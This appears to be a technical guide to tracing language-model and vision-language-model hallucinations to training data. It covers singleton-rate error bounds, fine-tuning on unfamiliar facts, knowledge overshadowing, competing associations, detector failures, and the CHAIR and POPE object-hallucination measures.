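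If training data explains the clock errors, a high share of the clocks in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's training data should show 10:10, and something in Llama 4 Scout's data or training should explain why it almost never gives that answer. Evidence on both points is missing.

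## Check whether the data held the fact too rarely

If a model's wrong answers vary instead of repeating a default, the training data may have contained too little about the fact. Kalai's birthday may be such a case, since DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for it. An investigator can check by counting how often facts of the same type occur in the data.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish "systematic" facts, which follow from rules, as the sum 17 + 38 follows from the rules of arithmetic, from "arbitrary" facts, which don't. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because nobody can work it out from other people's birthdays. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only from a text that states it. If the data never mention a person's birthday, every date is about equally plausible, and 364 of the 365 are wrong.

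Some facts fall between arbitrary and systematic. What a person had for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but it is partly systematic if they eat the same lunch every day. The estimates below apply to facts at the arbitrary end.

### Estimating what the data left out

To predict errors on arbitrary facts, an investigator needs to know how often people will ask about facts missing from the data. Nobody can count those facts directly, but the Good–Turing estimate infers their total probability from the facts that appear exactly once. The idea was Alan Turing's, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

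Suppose the training data consist of *n* statements drawn independently from the same source, and we draw one more. We want the probability that the extra statement gives a fact that none of the first *n* gave.

1. Put all *n* + 1 statements together. The last one is new exactly when its fact appears only once in the whole collection.
2. The order of independent draws carries no information, so the last statement is as likely as any other to be the only one of its kind.
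3. The probability that the last statement is new therefore equals the expected share of such one-off statements in the collection.
4. When *n* is large, leaving out one statement hardly changes this share, so we can estimate it from the training data alone.

If ten statements about birthdays mention Einstein four times, Marie Curie three times and three other people once each, the estimate is 3/10, meaning the next statement has about a 30% chance of being about someone new. The estimate is very rough with only ten statements, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of statements, whatever the distribution of facts.

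Kalai and colleagues use "singleton rate" for the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data; other papers call this the monofact rate. Examples in real training sets are not drawn independently, which makes the estimate less reliable. Singletons are hidden when websites copy a fact from one another, and new ones appear when developers remove duplicates.

### A lower bound on errors

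Kalai and Vempala use this estimate to prove a lower bound on hallucination for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it assigns a given probability have that probability, on average, in real text.

Suppose facts missing from the training data make up 20% of the facts in new text. A model that only repeated its training statements would assign them a total probability of 100%, but they make up only 80% of the facts in new text, so the model would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to assign at least about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

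For at least 99% of training sets, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√*n*

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training data are true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound cannot be much higher in general, by constructing a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. This model memorises every training statement and otherwise picks an unseen one at random, so it is useless as a language model.

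Kalai and colleagues extended the result in September 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". In their version, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, and the training text sometimes replies "I don't know" instead. With *N* training examples, the bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the training text give the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/*w*. A model can reply "I don't know" about as often as its training text does and still have a small *δ*, but if it does so much more often, *δ* becomes large and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors.

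Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test are consistent with this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements about birthdays. Of these, 200 concern people mentioned only once, and the other 800 concern 50 famous people mentioned 16 times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. (It is a share of statements. As a share of people, the singletons are 200 out of 250, or 80%.)

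If users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, about 20% of their birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

A large enough model could memorise the birthdays of all 200 people mentioned once, so these errors need not be about them. The estimate uses those 200 only to gauge how many people are missing from the data altogether. In practice, models also learn rare facts poorly, so they may make further errors about the 200.

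The 20% is an expectation, and the theorem guarantees much less for a small dataset. With 1,000 examples, the term (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* is about 2.4, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The 2023 bound guarantees nothing here for a dataset of any size, because its third term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. That bound suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as the full details of a citation.

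### Simulations that vary the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on data whose singleton rate they could set. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the records repeated. As the rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

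When the singleton rate is 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. A forecast based on the singleton rate alone would have overestimated these models' hallucination rate by a factor of about two.

They then fine-tuned four small transformers (the design behind modern language models) on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models hallucinated less when the data had fewer singletons.

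To test the role of calibration, they kept the singleton rate at 27.65% and made one of these models, T5-small, overconfident by showing it 5% of the examples ten times as often in the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The bound allows this drop because the model's calibration got worse.

Repeating facts in the training data is a limited remedy. Hallucination here means false statements in free generation, so a model can lower its rate by generating the repeated facts more often. This does not help a user who asks about someone absent from the training data. Timing also matters, since late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8 to 10%.

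In a dataset of fixed size, a lower singleton rate usually also means fewer different facts to learn, and Miao and Kearns's simulations do not separate the two effects.

### When guesses about unseen facts can be right

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dropped the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In chemistry, for example, known materials make some unknown ones more plausible than others. A model that gives probability to unseen statements will produce some true ones, which the researchers call discoveries, as well as false ones. We would expect one discovery for each hallucination among the plausible candidates if they have a 50% chance of being true, and one for every nine if the chance is 10%.

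They fine-tuned two open models to name a material from its chemical elements, properties and partial information about its structure. A singleton here is a combination of elements that occurs in only one training example, a looser definition than a fact stated once. The test materials entered a public database after the training data ended. Given 16 attempts at each material, one model, gpt-oss-20b, correctly named 21.3% of them at a singleton rate of 0% and 27.8% at 100%. On other unseen materials, from the same period as the training data, both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the singleton rate.

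Uzunoglu and colleagues also varied the singleton rate while keeping the number of different element combinations at 5,000. Discoveries still increased, so greater variety in the data does not explain the gain. They report this control only for discoveries, so variety may still explain part of the rise in hallucination that Miao and Kearns found.

Calibration mattered here too. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the data three or five times instead of once, its calibration worsened as the singleton rate rose, and the number of discoveries no longer increased.

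### What the bound leaves open

The bound concerns how often a model errs, not which wrong answer it will give. If nothing in the data favours one date over another, wrong birthdays should be scattered across the year. If they cluster, they have another cause, such as a default answer or overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so an investigator can count the singletons of each type and check whether types with more singletons have higher error rates. Kalai and Vempala expect few singletons among references to books and articles, since even an uncited paper tends to appear in several indexes and on its authors' web pages. Rarity is therefore a weak explanation for the references that language models have often invented. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may instead lack the capacity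 to store so many titles.

Even if error rates follow the singleton rate, this is only an association. A more direct test is to remove the documents that state a fact and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original result contains two claims. One is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and the other is that its hallucination rate roughly equals the probability of meeting an unseen fact. Both depend on the error terms. If some unseen facts are much more likely to come up than others, the proof yields only a weaker bound. The error term in that bound grows with the size of the training set until the bound no longer constrains the hallucination rate.

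A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. This worsens its calibration, but developers can accept that after pretraining to get fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure scores at least as well as one that says it doesn't know. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

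An investigator who tests a finished chatbot should count refusals separately from correct answers. The chatbot may have learned to refuse, so a low error rate does not show that the training data covered the facts well.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller dataset, for example to train it to answer questions. If the answers in that dataset are true but new to the model, fine-tuning can make it hallucinate about facts it previously got right.

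Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on biographies of 2,000 of them. They used 1,000 of these as "known" people for fine-tuning and held out the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people, whom the model had never encountered, were the "unknown" group.

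The researchers fine-tuned a baseline model only on questions about known people. For four other models, they replaced the people in the questions about one attribute with unknown people and left the rest of the fine-tuning data unchanged. They tested all five models on the held-out people, whose biographies every model had seen. They also used real-world questions, chosen because the original model appeared to know the answers.

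| Attribute taught with unknown people | Accuracy on this attribute: baseline | Accuracy on this attribute: after the change | Accuracy on real-world questions (baseline 19.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

In each case, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by more than half, while accuracy on the other three fell much less. With unknown birth years, for instance, accuracy on death years fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. Since only the fine-tuning data differed, the unknown facts caused the drop. The pattern was the same for real facts and for other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

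Accuracy also depended on the mix of known and unknown people within an attribute. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known people with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once unknown people dominated. When they removed the remaining known people, even a small number of unknown ones reduced accuracy severely. They conclude that an attribute taught entirely from unfamiliar facts is especially harmful. But removing the known people also left fewer questions about that attribute, and the reduced training may explain part of the drop.

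Longer training made the damage worse. In a version that used ordinary next-token training on questions and answers, unknown people lowered birth-year accuracy from 65.5% to 56.0%. With one example per update instead of 16, and therefore many more updates, they lowered it from 41.9% to 1.9%.

### How the errors spread to known facts

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to a change in attention. The model has to use the name to answer a question about a known person. As the share of unknown people in the fine-tuning data rose, the model attended less to names, and its accuracy fell. This is plausibly because an unfamiliar name does not at first help to predict the answer, while the rest of the question at least indicates whether the answer is a year or a university.

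To test this explanation, the researchers penalised changes in the output of the model's attention layers during fine-tuning. The model then made far fewer errors on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell even further than it did without the penalty. Changes in attention therefore seem to contribute to the errors, but reduced attention to names cannot be the whole explanation.

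The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on questions about people it didn't know that require a reasoning step, such as whether a person's birth year is odd. They then tested it on the original questions and altered versions of them, this time only about people it knew.

| Test question | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
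| Same as in training | 25.57% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.80% |
| Similar wording, different meaning (such as "even" for "odd") | 16.61% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.65% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.90% |

Rewording the question removed most of the damage, but changing its meaning while keeping the wording similar made little difference. The model had evidently linked its new behaviour more to the question's wording than to its subject.

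Ending the fine-tuning with known facts repaired much of the harm. The researchers fine-tuned a model on unknown people, then on known people for the last 20% of the data. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known people, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Accuracy also improved on attributes that the added examples did not cover, so the gain did not come only from repeating those facts.

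Experiments on real text also suggest that familiarity matters. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning a model on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning it on its own writing, filtered to keep only the claims that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) rated as true. The filtered writing was less accurate than the Wikipedia text, yet it produced more accurate models. When Mistral-7B wrote about new people, 54.9% of its claims were correct after training on Wikipedia biographies, and 76.6% were correct after training on its own filtered writing. On plots of books and films, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 47.4% to 25.8%, while fine-tuning on its own filtered writing raised it to 59.2%.

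A model's own writing differs from Wikipedia in both style and familiarity, so this comparison alone does not show which of the two matters. But when the researchers kept only the claims in the Wikipedia biographies that the probe rated as true, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.9%. Both sets of training claims came from Wikipedia and were equally long, so style is unlikely to explain the gain. More frequent refusals may have contributed, since the model declined 32.2% of prompts, up from 26.9%.

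## Check whether a common fact displaces a rarer one

A model can also get a fact wrong even when its training data contained it. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares most of its wording. The model answers roughly as if the prompt did not contain the word "singer". *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed searching prompts for a popular condition that hides a less popular one.

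When a common fact overshadows a rarer one, the model wrongly gives the answer that belongs to the common fact. The wording the two facts share triggers this answer as a kind of default. If the rarer fact were missing from the data, the expected errors would be scattered across different answers.

### Measuring the displacement

Zhang and colleagues' measure, *R*, is the hallucination rate divided by recall. Recall is how often the model gives the common answer to prompts for which that answer is right. The hallucination rate is how often it gives the same answer to prompts containing a word that makes the answer wrong.

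Suppose a model gives the common answer to 90% of the prompts where that answer is right and to 45% of the prompts where it is wrong. *R* is then 0.5. A value of 0 means the model never gives the common answer where it is wrong, and a value of 1 means the distinguishing word makes no difference to how often the model gives the common answer.

Dividing by recall matters when the model has learned the common fact badly. A hallucination rate of 10% is low if recall is 100%, but if recall is also 10%, the model is ignoring the distinguishing word. *R* leaves out all other wrong answers, so a low value does not mean the model knows the rare fact.

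### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues relate *R* to three quantities:

- relative popularity, *P*, the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one
- relative length, *L*, the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part
- model size, *S*, the number of parameters.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one token out of seven ("singer") distinguishes the rare fact, so *L* is 7. When two of the quantities stay fixed, *R* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the third:

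*R*(*P*) = α log(*P*/*P*c)  *R*(*L*) = β log(*L*/*L*c)  *R*(*S*) = γ log(*S*/*S*c)

The Greek letters and the values marked "c" are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each doubling of the ratio raises *R* by the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 has the same effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows indefinitely and a hallucination rate cannot exceed 100%.

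To fit the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so they knew exactly how often each "fact" occurred. They set the popularity ratio to 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. At 100:1, a group contained 100 sequences that ended in the common answer and one that ended in the rare answer. Each group had a single exception whatever the ratio, so the growing number of common examples probably caused the rise in errors. The singleton rate would not reflect this effect because it depends only on how many facts appear once.

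The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English, and used the fitted curves to forecast the models' error rates. In one task, five questions about the location of different events had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". Other tasks covered dates, gender, negation, logic, comparisons of numbers and altered proverbs. On average, the forecasts were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which is four percentage points if the actual rate is 50%.

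The pattern therefore holds for English sentences as well as random tokens. But the English examples had the same design, with many statements sharing one answer and a single exception. Web text states the same fact in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure popularity precisely in such data.

Their check on real training data used only a few prompts to OLMo-7B and counts of related mentions in Dolma, its open training corpus. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, it named Albert Einstein. In the second case, affirmative mentions outnumbered negated ones by only 11,365 to 7,265. These examples are consistent with overshadowing, but they are too few to test the shape of the law.

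The evidence on length in commercial models is also anecdotal. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but gave it a 50% chance when a longer prompt described the contents of the box. The word "dead" made up a smaller part of the longer prompt, as the law requires, but that prompt also looked more like the original thought experiment, which could also explain the change.

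Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on a model's prediction error for the common fact. The bound falls as the fact becomes more popular and the shared wording gets longer. They interpret this to mean that the model generalises the common pattern so well that it applies it to the exception too. The bound covers only the common fact, so their explanation of the error on the exception remains a hypothesis.

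### Do larger models overshadow more?

Zhang and colleagues report that *R* rises with model size. They suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common ones. But their models also differed in family and, in the fine-tuning tests, in batch size. The batch size was 16 for the Pythia and Phi models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, and 1 for three models with 6 or 7 billion.

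*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of random-token data but measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. It trained four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *R* often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. In larger models it rose sooner but stayed high for less time and fell faster.

Whether a larger model overshadows more than a smaller one therefore depends on when in training the researcher measures it. The larger model may have a higher rate early on, because it has already learned the common pattern, and a lower rate later, because it has memorised more of the exceptions.

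Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of overshadowing to changes in which statements contribute most to the loss. At first, the common statements account for most of it, so training concentrates on them. Once the model predicts these well, the exceptions make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. They also found that the model's attention to the distinguishing token increased as overshadowing declined.

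In a dataset of fixed size, a higher popularity ratio led to a faster recovery. This seems to contradict the log-linear law, but a higher ratio also left fewer exceptions to memorise. With 2.6 million tokens and six-token sequences, there is room for roughly 72,000 exceptions at 5:1 but only 4,300 at 100:1.

Experiments with random tokens are a poor basis for conclusions about how size affects real language models. A model can get a random exception right only by memorising it, whereas it can learn the meaning of "singer" from millions of other sentences, and a larger model may learn it better. On the other hand, a rare fact may appear only a few times in a real model's pretraining data, so the model may never reach the late stage in which overshadowing disappeared. The experiments support the claim that a more common competing fact causes more errors, at least when the number of exceptions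 is fixed, but they do not settle whether larger models make more of them.

### Competing associations

Real questions usually contain several cues, which may favour different answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes answering as a competition between paths, each consisting of a cue in the prompt (a "key") and the relation that the model retrieves with it (a "task"). In the paper's example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is strongly associated with "50 metres", but the decisive cue is "car wash", which requires taking the car.

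The paper proves that a model favours the wrong answer if the path to it was sufficiently more common in pretraining. The proof assumes that only two paths matter, that each leads to its own answer, and that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between them. It depends heavily on the last assumption, which rules out the evidence that would let a model override the more common association. Hu and colleagues say that this assumption suits cues that rarely occurred together in training. If a model has often seen both cues together, it may have learned which one matters.

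Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a follow-up from the same group, let the wording of the question shift the balance:

*P*(wrong) / *P*(right) ∝ [π(*w*) / π(*r*)] × [*P*(*q* | *w*) / *P*(*q* | *r*)]

Here *w* and *r* are the associations that lead to the wrong and the right answer, π is how common each was in pretraining, and *P*(*q* | *w*) is how strongly the question's wording *q* goes with *w*. If the wrong association is eight times as common but the wording fits the right one four times as well, the odds are still 2 to 1 for the wrong answer (taking the constant of proportionality as 1). The arithmetic is the same as for the blurred photograph, with the question's wording in place of the picture.

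### Models that know the facts but choose the wrong person

Hu and colleagues built ScientistQA to test whether models make such errors about facts they have learned. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. The model has to choose between the two names without a web search. Two separate probe questions check whether the model has learned the decisive facts about each person.

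| Model and setting | Error rate | Error rate when both probes were correct | Share of errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
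| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors concerned facts that the model had stated correctly when asked directly. Lucky guesses may explain some of those correct answers, but are unlikely to explain so many. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, so they could compare the two people when given the facts. Gemini's low error rates should be interpreted cautiously because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

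A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.30% of the questions, yet every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, for example, was wrong on 17.40% of them and 34.19% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from associations with particular awards, institutions or fields. They could not count those associations because the models' training data are not public.

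The competition also occurs when a model does not need to recall facts about people. In a set of 500 everyday questions, the prompt contained the requirement that decided the answer, as in the car wash example. Error rates were 36.4% for DeepSeek, 16.2% for Claude, 8.8% for GPT and 3.6% for Gemini. The questions were designed around tempting wrong answers, so these rates do not show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

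### Correct answers rest on equally strong associations

Tong and colleagues looked for the associations behind ScientistQA answers in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They neutralised one phrase at a time, such as the name of an award, by replacing its numerical representation with an average one. They then measured how far the model's preference between the two scientists moved, in log-probability per token of the name.

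The average shift was 0.453 for questions the model had answered wrongly and 0.500 for those it had answered correctly. Neutralising an unrelated phrase of the same length had almost no effect (0.037 and 0.000), so the model was responding to the content of the phrases.

The researchers also asked the model to write about each scientist and counted how often the phrase appeared. For wrong answers, it appeared in 41.4% of texts about the scientist whose profile contained it and 7.8% of texts about the other scientist. For correct answers, the figures were 38.5% and 6.5%.

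A strong association is therefore not a sign of error by itself. Models also need associations to answer correctly, so an investigator would probably find equally strong ones behind right and wrong answers. Conflict between associations was a somewhat better sign. Two phrases pushed strongly in opposite directions in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

To test whether this conflict produces errors, Tong and colleagues selected 91 wrongly answered questions, each with one phrase favouring the wrong person and one favouring the right person. They sampled ten new answers to each question under several conditions.

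| Phrase neutralised | Right person named | Wrong person named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong person | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right person | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Using a random phrase in place of the one favouring the wrong person left the rate of right answers at 38.0%, so the gain to 52.4% came from that particular phrase. The model still named the wrong person in 44.7% of answers, so a single misleading phrase was rarely the whole cause. The experiment shows that phrases in the prompt influence the answer, but not how the model learned the associations. Finding that out requires either phrase tracing or control over the training data.

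### Changing how often an association appears

Tong and colleagues also controlled the training data. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Within a pair, one person appeared often with institution B and rarely with institution F, and the other had the reverse pattern. The rare institution always appeared in 5% of a person's sentences, while the frequent one appeared in between 5% and 70%, in five steps. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts.

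After training, the model read short biographies of both people and chose which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the institution gave no reason to prefer either person. The researchers then replaced institution B with institution F and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the person it had seen more often with the institution shown.

| Share of sentences with the frequent link | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 | Ministral-3 |
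|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no imbalance) | .028 | .002 | .013 |
| 21% | .055 | .013 | .059 |
| 38% | .131 | .014 | .095 |
| 54% | .200 | .024 | .285 |
| 70% | .232 | .064 | .564 |

The preference rose with exposure in all three models, each with about 3 billion parameters. Every run started from the same model and differed only in the balance of the sentences, so the imbalance caused the shift.

The size of the effect, measured as a difference in log-probability per token of the name, varied widely. Qwen2.5's .232 multiplies the ratio between the two names' probabilities by about 1.26 for each token, whereas Llama-3.2's .064 multiplies it by only 1.07. Llama-3.2's result at the highest exposure also ranged from .021 to .124 across three random seeds. The same skew in the data can therefore matter much more in one model than in another, and the experiment does not explain why.

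The researchers trained only the last four blocks of layers, for two passes through 4,000 sentences, so the effect in full pretraining could be larger or smaller. They also report preferences instead of error rates, and a small shift in preference changes the answer only when the two candidates were already close.

### Why errors learned from correlations are confident

Many hallucination detectors rely on the model being uncertain when it guesses. The surname study by Wang and colleagues shows why this signal fails for errors learned from a spurious correlation, one that does not reflect a real connection between the cue and the answer. When a surname predicts the birth city 90% of the time, a model can give that city a probability of about 90% even for a person it has never encountered, because its confidence reflects how well the surname predicts the city.

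Wang and colleagues formalise the argument in a simplified setting where every input has a label of +1 or −1. In one region, where a correlation holds, 99% of inputs have the same label. In another, both labels are equally likely, so a model can only memorise each input's label individually. The model's output estimates the average label, and its distance from zero serves as the model's confidence. The average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the first region (or −0.98 if the common label is −1) and 0 in the second.

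A detector flags an answer as a possible hallucination if the model's confidence in it is below some threshold. With enough training data, the model's confidence on a new input from the first region approaches 0.98, so any threshold below that lets the answer through. The proof is for kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks, and it holds even for some models that fit every training example exactly. A model that only memorised would have almost no confidence on new inputs, which would make detection easy, but it would be useless outside its training data.

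Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Of the Wikipedia articles that mention either "computer scientist" or the Association, 7.85% mention both, compared with 0.99% for the Academy. Adve's name also appears slightly more often with the Association than with the Academy.

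### What detectors and refusal training miss

Wang and colleagues tested detectors on biographies whose surname correlation, ρ, they could control. They asked the model for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of invented people who differed from them only in middle name. Any birthplace given for an invented person was a hallucination. Some detectors used the model's token probabilities, one used its attention patterns, and others were linear probes on its internal states. Several worked well when ρ was 0, but most failed at 0.9.

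The researchers found a similar decline on real questions with the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, again using co-occurrence in Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for ρ. Most detectors did little better than chance when the entities in the question and the model's answer appeared together in the most articles, though this is only an association.

Refusal training also became less effective as ρ rose. The model said "I don't know" less often about unfamiliar people, and its accuracy on familiar people fell, almost entirely because it refused questions it should have answered. A plausible reason is that the model relied on the surname for both groups, which made familiar and unfamiliar people harder to tell apart.

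A detector may do better if it tests what an answer depends on instead of how confident the model is. Tong and colleagues built one that neutralises phrases in the question to find the most influential one, deletes it, and repeats the process on the shortened question. The deletion often makes the right answer the most likely one if the original answer was wrong, but tends to leave no answer clearly ahead if the original was correct. A classifier trained on these changes and on the model's internal states then estimates whether the original answer was wrong.

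The table compares detectors on ScientistQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the detector ranks every wrong answer as more suspicious than every correct one. For each type of detector, the table gives the best score among those tested.

| What the detector uses | All questions | Questions where the model knew the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated answers | .580 | .593 |
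| The model's internal states | .657 | .730 |
| The effect of removing phrases | .797 | .910 |
| The two scientists' full profiles | .987 | .926 |

Repeating the question barely helps, because a model that follows a strong association gives the same wrong answer each time. Removing phrases works much better, especially when the model knows the facts, but it requires access to the model's internals and, in this form, a rival answer for comparison. The method suits errors that depend on a few phrases. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems in which a mistake can arise at any step, it scored .747, while a detector based on internal states scored .806.

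## Count which objects appear together in images and captions

Vision-language models can also follow a common association instead of the evidence, for example by naming objects that a picture does not show. Researchers call this error object hallucination. It may arise because certain objects often appear together in the training data. If benches often appear with seated people, a model may add a bench to its description of a woman sitting on something else. An investigator can test this explanation by counting which objects appear together in the data, then checking whether the model names both objects of a common pair when a picture shows only one.

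### CHAIR: errors in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the measure CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and named objects of 80 kinds. CHAIR has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

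Suppose ten captions mention 30 objects in total. Three of the objects are not in the pictures, and two of those three are in the same caption. CHAIRi is then 10% and CHAIRs is 20%.

A program finds the objects in a caption by turning each word into its singular form and looking it up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one term so that it doesn't count a dog. An object counts as present in the picture if it appears in either COCO's labels or the captions people wrote for the picture.

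In the main test, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the models' captions contained a hallucinated object. Dining tables were the most common hallucination in all but one model, and they often appeared after the words "sitting" or "top", as in "sitting on top of a table". Models also tended to add laptops to pictures of cats and chairs to pictures of dogs.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A longer caption is more likely to contain at least one error, but CHAIRi also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so a larger share of the objects mentioned was wrong. CHAIR scores are therefore comparable only between captions written to the same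 prompt, and preferably of similar length.

### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable measure. It consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO pictures. Each picture has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three question sets, which share the same "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently:

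- The random set picks them at random.
- The popular set picks the three most frequent objects in the dataset that the picture lacks.
- The adversarial set picks the three missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the picture.

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

precision = correct "yes" answers ÷ all "yes" answers

recall = correct "yes" answers ÷ all questions whose right answer is "yes"

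F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

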